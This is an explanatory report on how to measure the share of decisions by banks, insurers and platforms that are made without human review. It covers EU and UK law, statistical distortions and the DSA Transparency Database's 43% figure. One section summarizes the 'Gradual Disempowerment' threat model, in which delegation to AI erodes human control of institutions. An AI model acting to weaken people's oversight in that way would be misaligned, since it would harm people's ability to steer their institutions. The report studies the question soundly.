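# How many organizational decisions are made without human review, and how fast the share is changing

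## What is a decision made without human review, and why count them?

Banks, insurers, online platforms, employers and government offices make a very large number of decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a claim, remove a post or interview an applicant. Software now makes many of these decisions before any employee has looked at them. People usually call these automated decisions, but laws and statistics define the term in different ways, so two sources can give very different figures for the same firm.

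### One loan application, four arrangements

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for €8,000 to replace her car. In the oldest arrangement, the bank's computers only store her file. A loan officer reads her payslips and bank statements, notices that her income dropped last spring, learns that she was on parental leave, and grants the loan.

Then the bank buys a scoring model, a program that uses past borrowers' records to estimate how likely a new one is to repay. Her score falls below the bank's threshold, and the officer's screen shows "decline". The officer opens the file anyway, sees the parental leave and grants the loan. This is a **partially automated decision**: software does part of the work, and the record names a person as taking part. Such a decision may or may not include **human review**, which means that a person examines the individual case and has the authority, information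 and time to change the outcome. Without those conditions, it is **nominal review**. For example, an officer who sees only the score, has forty seconds per file and must defend every departure from the recommendation to a manager will probably confirm whatever the screen shows.

Next, the bank lets the model's output stand unless somebody steps in. Refusals go out at five o'clock, and until then any officer may pull a file from the queue. On Monday an officer pulls hers and reads it, so the decision on her case is reviewed. On Tuesday the office is busy and nobody opens any files, so that day's decisions are fully automated. A **fully automated decision** is a decision on an individual case that takes effect with no person reviewing that case first, even if someone had the chance to. The popular phrase "human in the loop" is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions people review, because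 it describes how an organization designed a system, and under the same design people may read every file or none.

In the last arrangement the bank closes the queue, and the refusal arrives eleven seconds after she presses the button. She complains, and three weeks later an officer reads her file and reverses the refusal. The bank has now made two decisions about her, one fully automated and one human, and the first still counts as unreviewed. The seller of the car may have found another buyer by then, and no officer reads the file of an applicant who doesn't complain.

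Somebody at the bank chose the threshold, but choosing a rule for all applicants is not human review, which requires a person to examine the individual applicant.

Software can take over four jobs independently of one another. Detection is noticing something, such as an income on a form that does not match the payslip. Recommendation is proposing an outcome, decision is settling it, and execution is carrying it out, for instance by sending a letter or transferring money. If an officer approves a loan and a computer then pays it out, the bank has automated the execution but not the decision. If a model's refusal is final and a clerk prints and posts the letter, the decision is still fully automated. When a platform reports that software found 95% of the posts it removed, the figure measures detection and does not show how many of the removals a moderator checked.

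The quantity of interest is the **automated share**, which is the number of fully automated decisions divided by the number of all decisions of the same kind in the same period. It counts approvals and refusals equally, so it is useful to know the outcomes as well. A bank that approves 80% of its applicants by software and sends the rest to an officer has a high automated share, but the software refuses no one. A bank that refuses applicants by software and has a person review each case before approval could report the same share.

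The **human share** is one minus the automated share, and it is often the better number to watch. A move from 98% to 99% automated looks trivial, but it halves the proportion of cases that a person sees. The **halving time** expresses the speed of such a change. If the human share falls from h₀ to h₁ over t years, and goes on falling by the same proportion each year, it halves every

t × ln 2 / ln(h₀ / h₁) years.

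If a hypothetical lender's human share fell from 40% to 30% in two years, its halving time would be about 4.8 years. This estimate is weak because it assumes a steady rate of decline, especially when that assumption rests on only two data points.

### The word "solely"

The best-known legal test is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, and the EU's Court of Justice reads it the same way. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by national or EU law,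 or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the outcome. These rights apply after the decision, so a bank could honour all of them and still automate 100% of its decisions.

Article 22 covers only "solely" automated processing, but a firm cannot escape it by fabricating human involvement, according to the 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board later replaced. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result, the authorities treat the decision as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.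 The definition of human review given earlier is close to these conditions but adds an explicit requirement of time, because an officer with full authority to change a decision can do little to review it in forty seconds.

Proving which kind of involvement took place is hard. A refusal with an officer's name beside it looks the same whether she studied the file or clicked through it, and there is evidence from several fields that reviewers often do little more than confirm. In *Record Sufficiency*, a preprint on what a decision record should contain, Brandes (2026) built a set of mechanical checks and tested them on synthetic records. The checks could catch missing entries and some inconsistencies, but a false record passed all of them. Establishing that a record is true requires evidence from outside it. A regulator can therefore apply the guidelines to one bank by visiting it and watching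 people work, but a statistician with a table of ten million decisions mostly has to trust the column marked "human".

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract (Case C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether a person will repay. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan almost every time. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's act counted as a decision, the lender would have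 to explain a score it lacked the information to explain, while the agency that had the information would not have to.

Under SCHUFA, the company that makes the legally relevant decision may not be the one that reports it. A lender could truthfully report that an employee signs off every refusal. But if the employee always follows the credit agency's score, the review is nominal, and the Court would attribute the automated decision to the agency. Adding the two firms' figures together would then count the same applicant twice.

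The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a much looser test. The European Commission explains that a platform must send users a statement of reasons whenever it removes or restricts their content, and Brandes notes that the statement must disclose whether the platform used automated means. This test covers many decisions that Article 22 leaves out, such as a removal that software suggested and a moderator carefully considered.

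### Laws on the move

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the British version, which covers automated decisions, with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is roughly the test European authorities had set out in guidance. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers may add detail by regulation. The Act also reverses the default, so that organizations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This general permission excludes decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A British lender therefore has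 less legal reason than before to keep an employee in the process.

The EU may partly relax its general ban on solely automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa also reads it as a departure from the general ban. Both organizations oppose the change, but their reading fits the Commission's wording, which describes solely automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions.

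National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, were less keen. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the compromise draft's apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It also appears to keep, in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles), a narrower clarification from the Commission's text about when such a decision is "necessary" for a contract. Under that clarification, the fact that a person could have taken the decision does not stop a firm from leaving it to software.

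That clarification could matter more than the argument about architecture. Under the 2018 guidelines, a firm has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and a bank that employs loan officers has trouble arguing that it needs to decide without them. With the clarification, the bank would no longer have to show that need. Some banks would probably drop human review. Others would drop review that was only nominal, and their automated share would jump in the statistics even though staff hadn't been reading those files before.

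The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note of 11 June, left that recital unchanged, and its list of the draft's simplifications to the GDPR has no entry on automated decisions. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two reports on the GDPR changes, Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, do not mention Article 22, so the May and June papers remain the better guide to where governments stand on it. Negotiations with the European Parliament start once its members have agreed their own position. Article 22 applies as it stands until the two sides agree and the amendment takes effect.

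The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This category includes software for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and judging eligibility for public benefits. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organizations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act usually doesn't require a person to review each case before the decision takes effect, so a bank might comply even on a day when its staff reviewed no cases.

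These duties were due to apply from August 2026. On 13 May, ambassadors of the member states confirmed a compromise on amending the Act, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The AI part of the package was adopted on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A separate directive on platform work has its own rules for software that manages workers. The oversight duties for high-risk AI therefore explain very little in the period the available figures cover, and Article 22 is the older and more relevant constraint.

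### Why anyone wants the series

Regulators can use these numbers because the automated share indicates how much people must rely on their right to complain. Researchers who study the long-run effects of AI have a different concern, which is that humanity could lose control of its own institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if no AI system ever seizes power. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the institutions need human labour and thought to function, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to exert any. If AI takes over the work, people lose the second kind of influence, and the first weakens as a result.

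Kulveit and colleagues propose that competition pushes firms to hand authority to software. A company that keeps strict human oversight is slower and more expensive than a rival that automates, and eventually it either follows or fails. Expectations speed this up, because a firm that expects to automate a job has less reason to train people for it. In lending, that would mean fewer new loan officers and, after some years, few people left who could take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect regulation to hold reliably, because companies that grow rich through automation can spend the money on influencing the rules. They think people's eventual loss of influence could be irreversible and could end in human extinction.

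Data on loan applications cannot establish a conclusion that large, but some of the early steps are observable. Kulveit and colleagues write, without giving a count, that firms and consumers have so far delegated only a small number of choices, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individual people still guide most economic activity. If they are right about the direction, the automated share should rise in one sector after another, including in decisions that used to call for judgment, and organizations that keep human review should come under pressure to drop it.

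A rise in the automated share of decisions would, on its own, be weak evidence that people are losing control, because so much automation is old, rule-based and harmless. A payment terminal that declines a card over its limit makes a fully automated decision, and no one wants a clerk to review it. France restricted decisions that judged people's conduct solely from a computerized profile in 1978, and the EU adopted a similar rule in 1995, long before organizations could delegate decisions to language models. If a bank replaces a clerk who applies a fixed table with a program that applies the same table, its automated share rises, but the people who wrote the table keep as much control as they had.

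The share of decisions made without human review can also rise while people review the same number of cases. If loan officers review 500 of 1,000 applications one year and 500 of 2,000 the next, the automated share goes from 50% to 75%. Whether people have lost influence depends on what the extra 1,000 applications are. They may be for small loans that the bank would never have offered if it had to pay someone to assess them.

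*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. We cannot test that assumption by counting past decisions, and the share made without human review may rise for five years and then flatten once the easy cases run out.

A steady recorded share would not refute Kulveit and colleagues either, because it could hold for years while officers went from reading files to approving them in batches. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear also concerns choices that no register of individual cases contains, such as where a company invests or which suppliers it uses. Stronger evidence would be a fall in human review of decisions that need discretion, at firms that tried to keep it and could not afford to, together with signs that these firms could no longer reverse the change.

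## How is the share measured, and what distorts it?

The automated share is A = F / N, where F is the number of fully automated decisions and N is the total number of decisions. Some industries already use this ratio. OpsDog's *Claims Auto-Adjudication Rate*, a commercial benchmark for health insurers, divides the number of claims that software approves or denies without manual review by the number of all claims the insurer decides in the same period.

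OpsDog also tells insurers to exclude claims that staff later corrected from the count of claims settled by software. If software settles 850 of 1,000 claims and staff rework 50 of those, the insurer reports 80% instead of 85%. The 80% is more useful to a manager who wants to know how much work the software saved, but the share decided without human review is 85%, because nobody reviewed those 50 decisions before the claimants received them.

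### Choosing what to count

N depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose a lender's software checks an applicant's identity and then her income, and a loan officer then decides whether to lend. The automated share is 67% if an analyst counts steps and 0% if the analyst counts applications. Counting applications is better here because the applicant receives one answer, and a person decided it. But if failing the income check automatically ends the application, the software has refused her, and the case belongs in F.

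The DSA Transparency Database, the European Commission's public collection of statements of reasons, has a similar problem. According to *API and Schema*, the Commission's technical description of the database, one statement can cover removing a video, stopping payments to its maker and suspending her account, but the statement has only one entry for how far software made the decision. If software removed the video and an employee suspended the account, that entry has to cover both.

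Cases can also be missing from the data, and the missing ones are often refusals. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications. It approves 6,000, of which software alone decides 5,400. It refuses 4,000, of which software alone decides 400 and officers review the rest. Software alone has then decided 90% of the approvals, 10% of the refusals and 58% of all applications. If the lender publishes a figure for "loans", that figure will be 90%, because a refused application never becomes a loan. Upstart (2026), a US company whose software assesses borrowers for lenders, publishes its figure for loans.

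A firm may have good reason to automate approvals but not denials. An insurer that wrongly pays a €60 claim loses €60, but wrongly denying the claim can lead to a complaint and an appeal that cost far more to handle. The insurer might therefore let software pay small claims and have an examiner review every proposed denial.

Machine-learning researchers face a related difficulty, the selective labels problem. Lenders, for example, see repayment outcomes only for the applicants they approve. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference", a family of methods that estimate the missing outcomes of refused applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) states that tests on approved applicants alone are misleading about how accurate and fair a credit algorithm is for everyone who applies.

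These methods estimate repayment and can't show whether a person or software made a decision. An outsider who knows the approval rate and the automated share of approvals can still calculate a range for the automated share of all decisions. If a lender approves 60% of applicants and software alone makes 90% of those approvals, the share for all applications is between 54% (if people made every refusal) and 94% (if software made every refusal).

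The EU database has the opposite gap, since the European Commission collects statements only about restrictions, not about decisions to leave content up. Adding the missing decisions would be difficult because the automated share depends on what counts as a decision. If a platform's software scans every upload and leaves nearly all of them alone, and each scan counts, the share approaches 100%. It could be much lower if only the posts that users complained about count.

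The formula also gives every case the same weight. An analyst can instead weight cases by their stakes, dividing the total stakes of the fully automated cases by the total for all cases. If a bank's software grants 900 loans of €1,000 and its officers grant 100 mortgages of €200,000, the bank's automated share is 90% by count and about 4% by money. The automated share can also differ a lot between a real lender's products. In *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Upstart put the fully automated share of its home loans at just "more than one quarter".

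Money is a poor measure of harm, however. Wrongly refusing a family a €400 benefit it needs for rent can do more harm than wrongly refusing a rich applicant a €40,000 car loan. No agreed scale exists for comparing such harms, so a harm-weighted share would mostly reflect its author's choice of weights. It is easier to publish a separate share for serious decisions and define which decisions count as serious. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how far AI companies automate their own research, similarly includes a separate survey measure for high-stakes decisions, such as which models to train and deploy.

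The choice of period can distort the share. Suppose software settles half of an insurer's claims on the day they arrive, people settle the other half a month later, and the number of new claims grows by 10% a month. If the insurer counts claims by the month in which it settles them, its automated share is about 52%, because people are settling claims from the previous month, when fewer arrived. Counting claims by the month they arrived gives the correct 50%.

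Overlapping periods cause a different error by hiding part of a recent change. The summary on the EU database's front page covers the most recent 180 days, so two readings taken 90 days apart share half their days. If the platforms changed their practice abruptly on the day of the earlier reading, the later one would show only half of the change. The Commission keeps the daily files available for 18 months and aggregated statistics for five years, so checking older totals against individual statements requires saved copies of the files.

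Finally, F depends on how organizations label their cases. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit, found that Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of full automation in their own reports, yet labelled none of their statements in the database as fully automated. A case labelled as human-reviewed can also have received only nominal review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) criticizes counts of AI agents' work for measuring quantity over quality, and proposes planting flawed proposals and recording how many of them the human reviewers override. An insurer could do the same with claims to measure how often its reviewers catch flawed decisions, which its case records cannot show.

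### Decisions, firms and systems

Only case records, which have one row per decision, directly show what share of decisions is automated across many organizations. A company disclosure covers only one firm, surveys usually measure how many organizations use a tool, and public registers list systems rather than individual decisions.

In a hypothetical market, 100 lenders each decide 10,000 applications a year, one million in all. Eighty of them use a scoring tool. Sixty of these use it only for recommendations, and an officer reads every file. The other twenty use it to decide a quarter of their applications without human review, or 20 × 2,500 = 50,000 decisions. A survey would correctly report that 80% of lenders use the tool, and case records would correctly show that 5% of decisions are fully automated. One of the twenty might disclose that 25% of its own decisions are. A register would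 list 80 systems if each lender had its own, or one if they had all bought the same product and the register listed products.

Either number can also change without the other. If ten more lenders buy the tool and use it only for recommendations, adoption rises to 90% and the automated share stays at 5%. If the twenty lenders that already let the tool decide double the number of decisions it makes, the automated share rises to 10% and adoption stays the same.

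Even surveys of AI adoption disagree widely, depending on what they count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares two of them. In a Census Bureau survey, about 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025. In a survey of executives, firms using AI employed about 78% of the labour force. Large firms adopt AI more often, and firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but have 56.2% of jobs. Allen thinks differences in units and samples are probably the main reason for the gap.

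Weighting by employment seems to explain less than a quarter of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's own survey this way and gets 32%, still far below 78%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the questions are worded, who answers them and which firms take part. None of these figures is a share of decisions. In the same working paper, 66% of the firms that use AI use it only to augment tasks.

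### When the total moves and nobody's practice does

Write wᵢ for organization i's weight, meaning its part of all decisions, and aᵢ for its own automated share. The total is then

A = Σ wᵢ aᵢ

The share can change because organizations change their practice, or because some organizations start to supply a larger part of the decisions. A change that comes only from the second cause is a **composition effect**. The European Commission put the EU database's headline share at 43% in early September 2026. That figure is very exposed to composition effects because it pools 367 platforms, and one of them, Google Shopping, files most of the statements, according to Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*.

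The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published an exact way to separate the two causes in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula, which in this notation is

ΔA = Σ w̄ᵢ Δaᵢ + Σ āᵢ Δwᵢ

Here Δ is the change between two periods, and a bar marks the average of a variable's values in those periods. The sum with Δaᵢ is the within-organization part, and the sum with Δwᵢ is the composition part.

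Alder and Birch are two invented insurers. Alder automates most of its decisions, while people at Birch still read nearly every claim. Then Birch starts selling dental cover and receives four times as many claims. The table gives two versions of the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, same practice | Year 2, both automate more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder's decisions | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
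| Alder's automated share | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Birch's decisions | 200,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Birch's automated share | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Total automated share | 74% | 50% | 57.5% |

If neither insurer changes its practice, the combined share still falls by 24 points. Alder's weight drops from 0.8 to 0.5 and Birch's rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the composition part is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.3 = −0.24, which is the entire fall. But the number of fully automated decisions rises from 740,000 to 800,000.

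If both insurers automate more, the combined share of decisions made without human review still falls by 16.5 points. The within-organization part is 0.65 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.10, or +6.75 points, and the composition part is −23.25 points. Someone who saw only the combined share might report that the insurers were bringing back human review, when both had reduced it.

The split depends on the choice to use averages. With Year 1 weights and shares instead, the same change splits into +6 and −24, with 1.5 points left over because weights and shares moved together. Kitagawa's three-part version reports this remainder separately as an interaction.

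Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, found that the growth rate of the world's population was still rising in the late 1970s, although the growth rates of individual countries were falling on average. This happened because fast-growing countries made up a growing share of the total. The paper also lists a simpler explanation for any change in an average, which is that the data are wrong. Data errors are worth ruling out first, because the formula will split a reporting error into direct and compositional parts just as it splits a real change.

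Outsiders can use published counts and shares to split a change in the overall share into changes in organizations' practice and changes in composition. The split requires a share for each organization in both periods, but a firm that has just started reporting has no earlier share. Analysts often have to assume that its practice was the same before, which attributes its whole effect to composition. A firm's own share can also change because it sells different products, and the analyst then has to repeat the split within the firm.

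The split doesn't identify causes, either. The US Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* warns that a factor can strongly predict who is poor and still explain little of the change in poverty between two years. Similarly, a claim's complexity may largely determine whether a person reads it, but complexity contributes nothing to the composition part if the mix of simple and complex claims stays the same.

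### Halving time

If the human share falls from h₀ to h₁ in t years, its halving time is t · ln 2 / ln(h₀ / h₁). Halving time is more informative than percentage points when the automated share is high. For example, suppose the automated share rises ten points in one year, either from 50% to 60% or from 85% to 95%. In the first case the human share falls from 50% to 40%, a halving time of 3.1 years. In the second it falls from 15% to 5%, a halving time of about seven and a half months, and the reviewing work falls by two-thirds if the number of cases is constant. If the human share rises, the formula gives a negative number whose absolute value is the doubling time.

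Small errors in the reported share change the halving time a great deal when the share is near 100%. Suppose a firm reports 97% one year and 98% the next, both rounded to whole numbers. Taken at face value, these figures give a halving time of 1.7 years. But the human share may have fallen from 3.5% to 1.5%, a halving time of about ten months, or it may have stayed at 2.5%. A disclosure of "more than 90%" is worse, because a firm could repeat it truthfully every year while its human share fell from 9% to 1%.

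Composition effects also distort the halving time. In the last column of the table, the human share of the total rises from 26% to 42.5%, so it has no halving time. If the analyst holds the weights at Year 1 values, the share falls from 26% to 20%, and the halving time is 2.6 years. With Year 2 weights, the halving time is 4.3 years, and an honest estimate would report both figures.

Two measurements can't establish a trend, because they fit many different histories. Suppose the human share was 20% last year and is 15% now. Next year it would be 11.25% if the decline is proportional, 10% if it is linear, and 15% if the drop came from a one-off reorganization. A third measurement could rule out the one-off change, but distinguishing the other two would take very good data.

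The definition may also have changed between measurements. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and instead asked whether they used it in any business function. Allen shows that the recorded rate in manufacturing jumped by 7.5 points, or 159%. The new question presumably caused much of that increase, so a halving time calculated across the change would be meaningless.

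### Checking a published figure

- What counts as one decision, and would a person who was refused appear in the data?
- Did software make the decision, or did it only detect, recommend or carry out? Who chose the label, and has anyone tested whether the human reviews are real?
- Is the figure a share of decisions, money, employees or organizations, or is it a number of systems?
- Do serious decisions have their own figure?
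- Which organizations supply most of the cases, and did their weights change between the dates?
- Are there at least three readings with the same definition and length of period, precise enough to show a change in the human share?

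## What share of content moderation decisions does the EU database record as fully automated?

On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 43% of decisions as fully automated. In the previous 180 days, 367 online platforms had filed 3,804,771,378 statements of reasons. If the platforms labelled them correctly, software alone restricted a post, product or account about 1.64 billion times in that period, or about nine million times a day.

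### From a removed clip to a row in the database

When a video app removes a clip, it must give the uploader a statement of reasons and send the European Commission a copy, without personal details, for its database. The duty to send a copy applies only to online platforms, meaning services that spread users' material to the public, so the database does not cover files deleted by other hosting services, such as cloud storage firms.

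A platform registers with its national regulator, tests its submissions in a "sandbox" version of the site, and then files statements through a web form or an automatic connection that accepts up to 100 at a time. The sandbox holds trial data, so its totals don't measure actual moderation decisions. Each statement gives the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, the relevant dates and an account of the facts. It doesn't include the content itself or the result of any appeal, so a researcher can't use the database to check a decision against the content or find out whether the platform later restored it.

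Platforms must fill in two fields about automation. The first is a yes/no field about detection, which the European Commission's technical description defines in a garbled sentence: "This indicates to us that decision taken in respect of automatically detected means." Presumably "yes" means that software found the content. The second field is about the decision, and its options are "Fully automated", "Partially automated" and "Not Automated". The description doesn't define the boundaries between these options, and a sample error message on the same page is still worded for a yes/no field.

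Some cases are easy to label. If a user reports a clip and a moderator watches and removes it, the platform answers "no" for automated detection and "not automated" for the decision. If software finds and removes the clip by itself, the answers are "yes" and "fully automated". But if software flags the clip and a moderator decides whether to remove it, one platform might choose "not automated" because a person made the decision, and another might choose "partially automated" because software selected what the person saw.

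The "partially automated" label can cover very different amounts of human attention. It fits both a moderator who studies each case alongside a software recommendation and one who reviews cases only nominally. It could even apply when a moderator rejects one image and a program then removes 10,000 copies of it. Each removal is fully automated in the sense used here, because nobody looks at the individual copies, but the platform could still defend the label because a person judged the original image.

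The database rejects a statement if its automation field is empty or contains an unlisted option, but it doesn't check whether a listed option is true. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) audited the filings of the eight largest social platforms in the EU. They found that the platforms interpret the degrees of automation differently, and they want the Commission to define those degrees more explicitly.

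The 43% is therefore the share of decisions that platforms labelled "fully automated". The other 57% combines decisions labelled "partially" and "not automated", and software may have made some of these alone, so it is not a reliable measure of the share made by humans.

### How far back the figures go

The database's front page shows one value at a time. Ten days earlier, on 23 August, the European Commission had put the share at 42%, with 3,714,634,412 statements from 365 platforms. The rise from 42% to 43% is almost no evidence of how fast the share is changing, because the two 180-day windows overlap by 170 days and both percentages are rounded to whole numbers. The true share may have gone from 42.4% to 42.5%, or from 41.5% to 43.4%.

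A much longer series could be built from the files the Commission publishes for each day's submissions. Each file has one row per statement and comes in a full version and a "light" version without the longest text fields. The files are hard to handle because of their size. *DSA Transparency database tools*, the Commission's guide to a free program called dsa-tdb, puts the whole archive at 4.1 terabytes in October 2024, growing by 5 to 10 gigabytes a day. The program downloads the files, checks that they are intact, and counts the statements for each combination of platform, date, category, automation label and other fields. The resulting table takes up about one gigabyte.

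Ready-made monthly counts are also available, at roughly seven megabytes a month, according to Maynard. A companion page, Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, combines them into monthly totals since September 2023 for the 60 largest filers, broken down by automation label. Anyone can therefore calculate a monthly automated share for each large platform over three years. Checking the counts against individual statements is more urgent, because the 18-month limit on daily files means that those for July 2025 start to disappear in late December 2026.

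Researchers have mostly studied separate periods of the data. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023, covering shops and app stores as well as social media. It concluded that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of their decisions automatically.

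That finding does not necessarily conflict with the headline figure of 43%. Papaevangelou and Votta's sample contains far fewer platforms, and "automatically" may include decisions that a platform labels as partially automated. Reading the two figures as a trend would suggest a steep fall in automation that may never have happened.

The best comparison over time is between *The DSA Transparency Database*, an early audit of the first 100 days (25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024), and its successor by Trujillo and colleagues, which covers the second half of 2025. Both examine the same eight social platforms and use the same fields. The Commission revised the database on 1 July 2025, but the changes it listed affect categories and keywords, not the automation fields.

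### One shopping service outweighs everybody else

In the first 100 days, 16 very large platforms filed 1.486 billion statements. Google Shopping filed 67.8% of them, or about ten million a day, while the fashion retailer Zalando filed nine in total. According to Maynard, Google Shopping now files hundreds of millions a month, nearly all of them for product listings that Google removed as outside the scope of the service.

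The database's front page fits that description. The most common violation listed there is a catch-all, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which absorbed the old category "scope of platform service" in July 2025. Prohibited products and faulty consumer information are the next most common. The typical decision in the 43% is probably to delist a product, which is not what most people picture when they hear "content moderation".

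The headline figure of 43% thus depends heavily on the automation label that Google gives to delisted products. The two audits concern social media and do not analyse that label. If Google Shopping still files 67.8% of all statements, the share of its own statements labelled fully automated would be between about 16% and 63%. The low end assumes that every other platform labels all its statements as fully automated, which would supply 32.2 of the 43 percentage points, and the high end assumes that the others label none that way.

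If Google Shopping files more than 57% of the statements, it can't be using one label for all of them. If it labelled them all "fully automated", the headline share would be above 57%, and if it labelled none that way, the share would be below 43%. Google may treat some kinds of listing differently from others, or it may have switched labels during the 180 days. If it switched, the headline share will keep changing for months as the 180-day window moves past the switch, even if nobody changes their practice again.

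The same uncertainty means the headline share can't be compared with 2023. The eight social platforms filed 23.8% of the statements in the first 100 days and labeled about half of those as fully automated, which is 12% of all statements. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining 76% could also have been fully automated. The overall share in late 2023 was therefore somewhere between 12% and 88%, so today's 43% could be a large rise or a large fall.

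The number of statements filed each month has also varied widely. *European Commission Publishes Interactive Summary of Platform Content Moderation Data* (2024), a note from the US privacy organization EPIC, put the total at nearly 3.5 billion statements on 1 February 2024. If both counts are right, platforms filed about two billion statements in the month after the first 100 days, more than four times the earlier rate. By the summer of 2026, the rate had fallen to about 640 million a month. Maynard's estimate of "a couple of billion" a month fits early 2024 much better than 2026. Google Shopping is the most likely cause of such large swings because it files more statements than all other platforms combined.

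The growth in the number of platforms matters much less. Only very large platforms had to file at launch, and the European Commission extended the duty to all but micro and small firms from 17 February 2024. Nordot's *Companies see backlog in DSA transparency database* reported in June 2024 that filing by smaller platforms had barely begun. Hundreds of firms have joined since, but by Maynard's count the 60 largest filers account for about 99.97% of all statements. If that proportion held in the summer of 2026, the other 307 platforms together filed roughly one million of the 3.8 billion. Even if they had fully automated all those decisions, the headline share would still be 43%.

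### What the social platforms put on their labels

The table compares five of the eight social platforms in the two audits. Each platform's weight is its share of all statements the eight filed, which totaled 353 million in the first period and 630 million in the second.

| Platform | Weight, late 2023 | Weight, second half of 2025 | Decision label, late 2023 | Decision label, second half of 2025 |
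| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 52.3% | 26.9% | 92% fully automated | 91% fully automated |
| Facebook | 22.4% | 29.2% | 99% partially automated | none fully automated |
| Pinterest | 17.1% | 26.8% | 98% partially automated | 99% partially automated |
| Instagram | 2.3% | 8.4% | 93% partially automated | none fully automated |
| X | under 0.2% | under 0.1% | all not automated | nearly all not automated |

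YouTube submitted most of the remaining statements, accounting for 5.5% of all statements in 2023 and 8.2% in 2025. In 2023 it used every combination of labels. Software detected the content and a person decided in 51% of its statements, 28% were fully automated, and 16% involved no automation. LinkedIn's most common combination was detection by software and a decision without automation, at 64%, and Snapchat reported no automation in 74% of its statements. LinkedIn and Snapchat submitted too few statements to affect the total.

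The automation labels barely changed in two years, but for most platforms this doesn't establish that their practices stayed the same. Facebook, Pinterest and X each put a single label on practically every decision, which may be a default set when the company connected its systems to the database. A platform that files this way could dismiss half its moderators and still report the same share of automated decisions. TikTok and YouTube divide their statements between labels, so their figures could show a gradual change.

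X's claim that it moderates without automation is hard to believe given its own statements. It reported making every decision in 2023, and practically all of them in 2025, on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible without automation. In 2025 X also classified almost all the restricted content as "synthetic media", such as AI-generated images, and only a few dozen items as text, although X is mainly a service for short written posts. X files so few statements that the error barely affects the total, but a table that gave each platform equal weight would make X look as if it relied heavily on human review.

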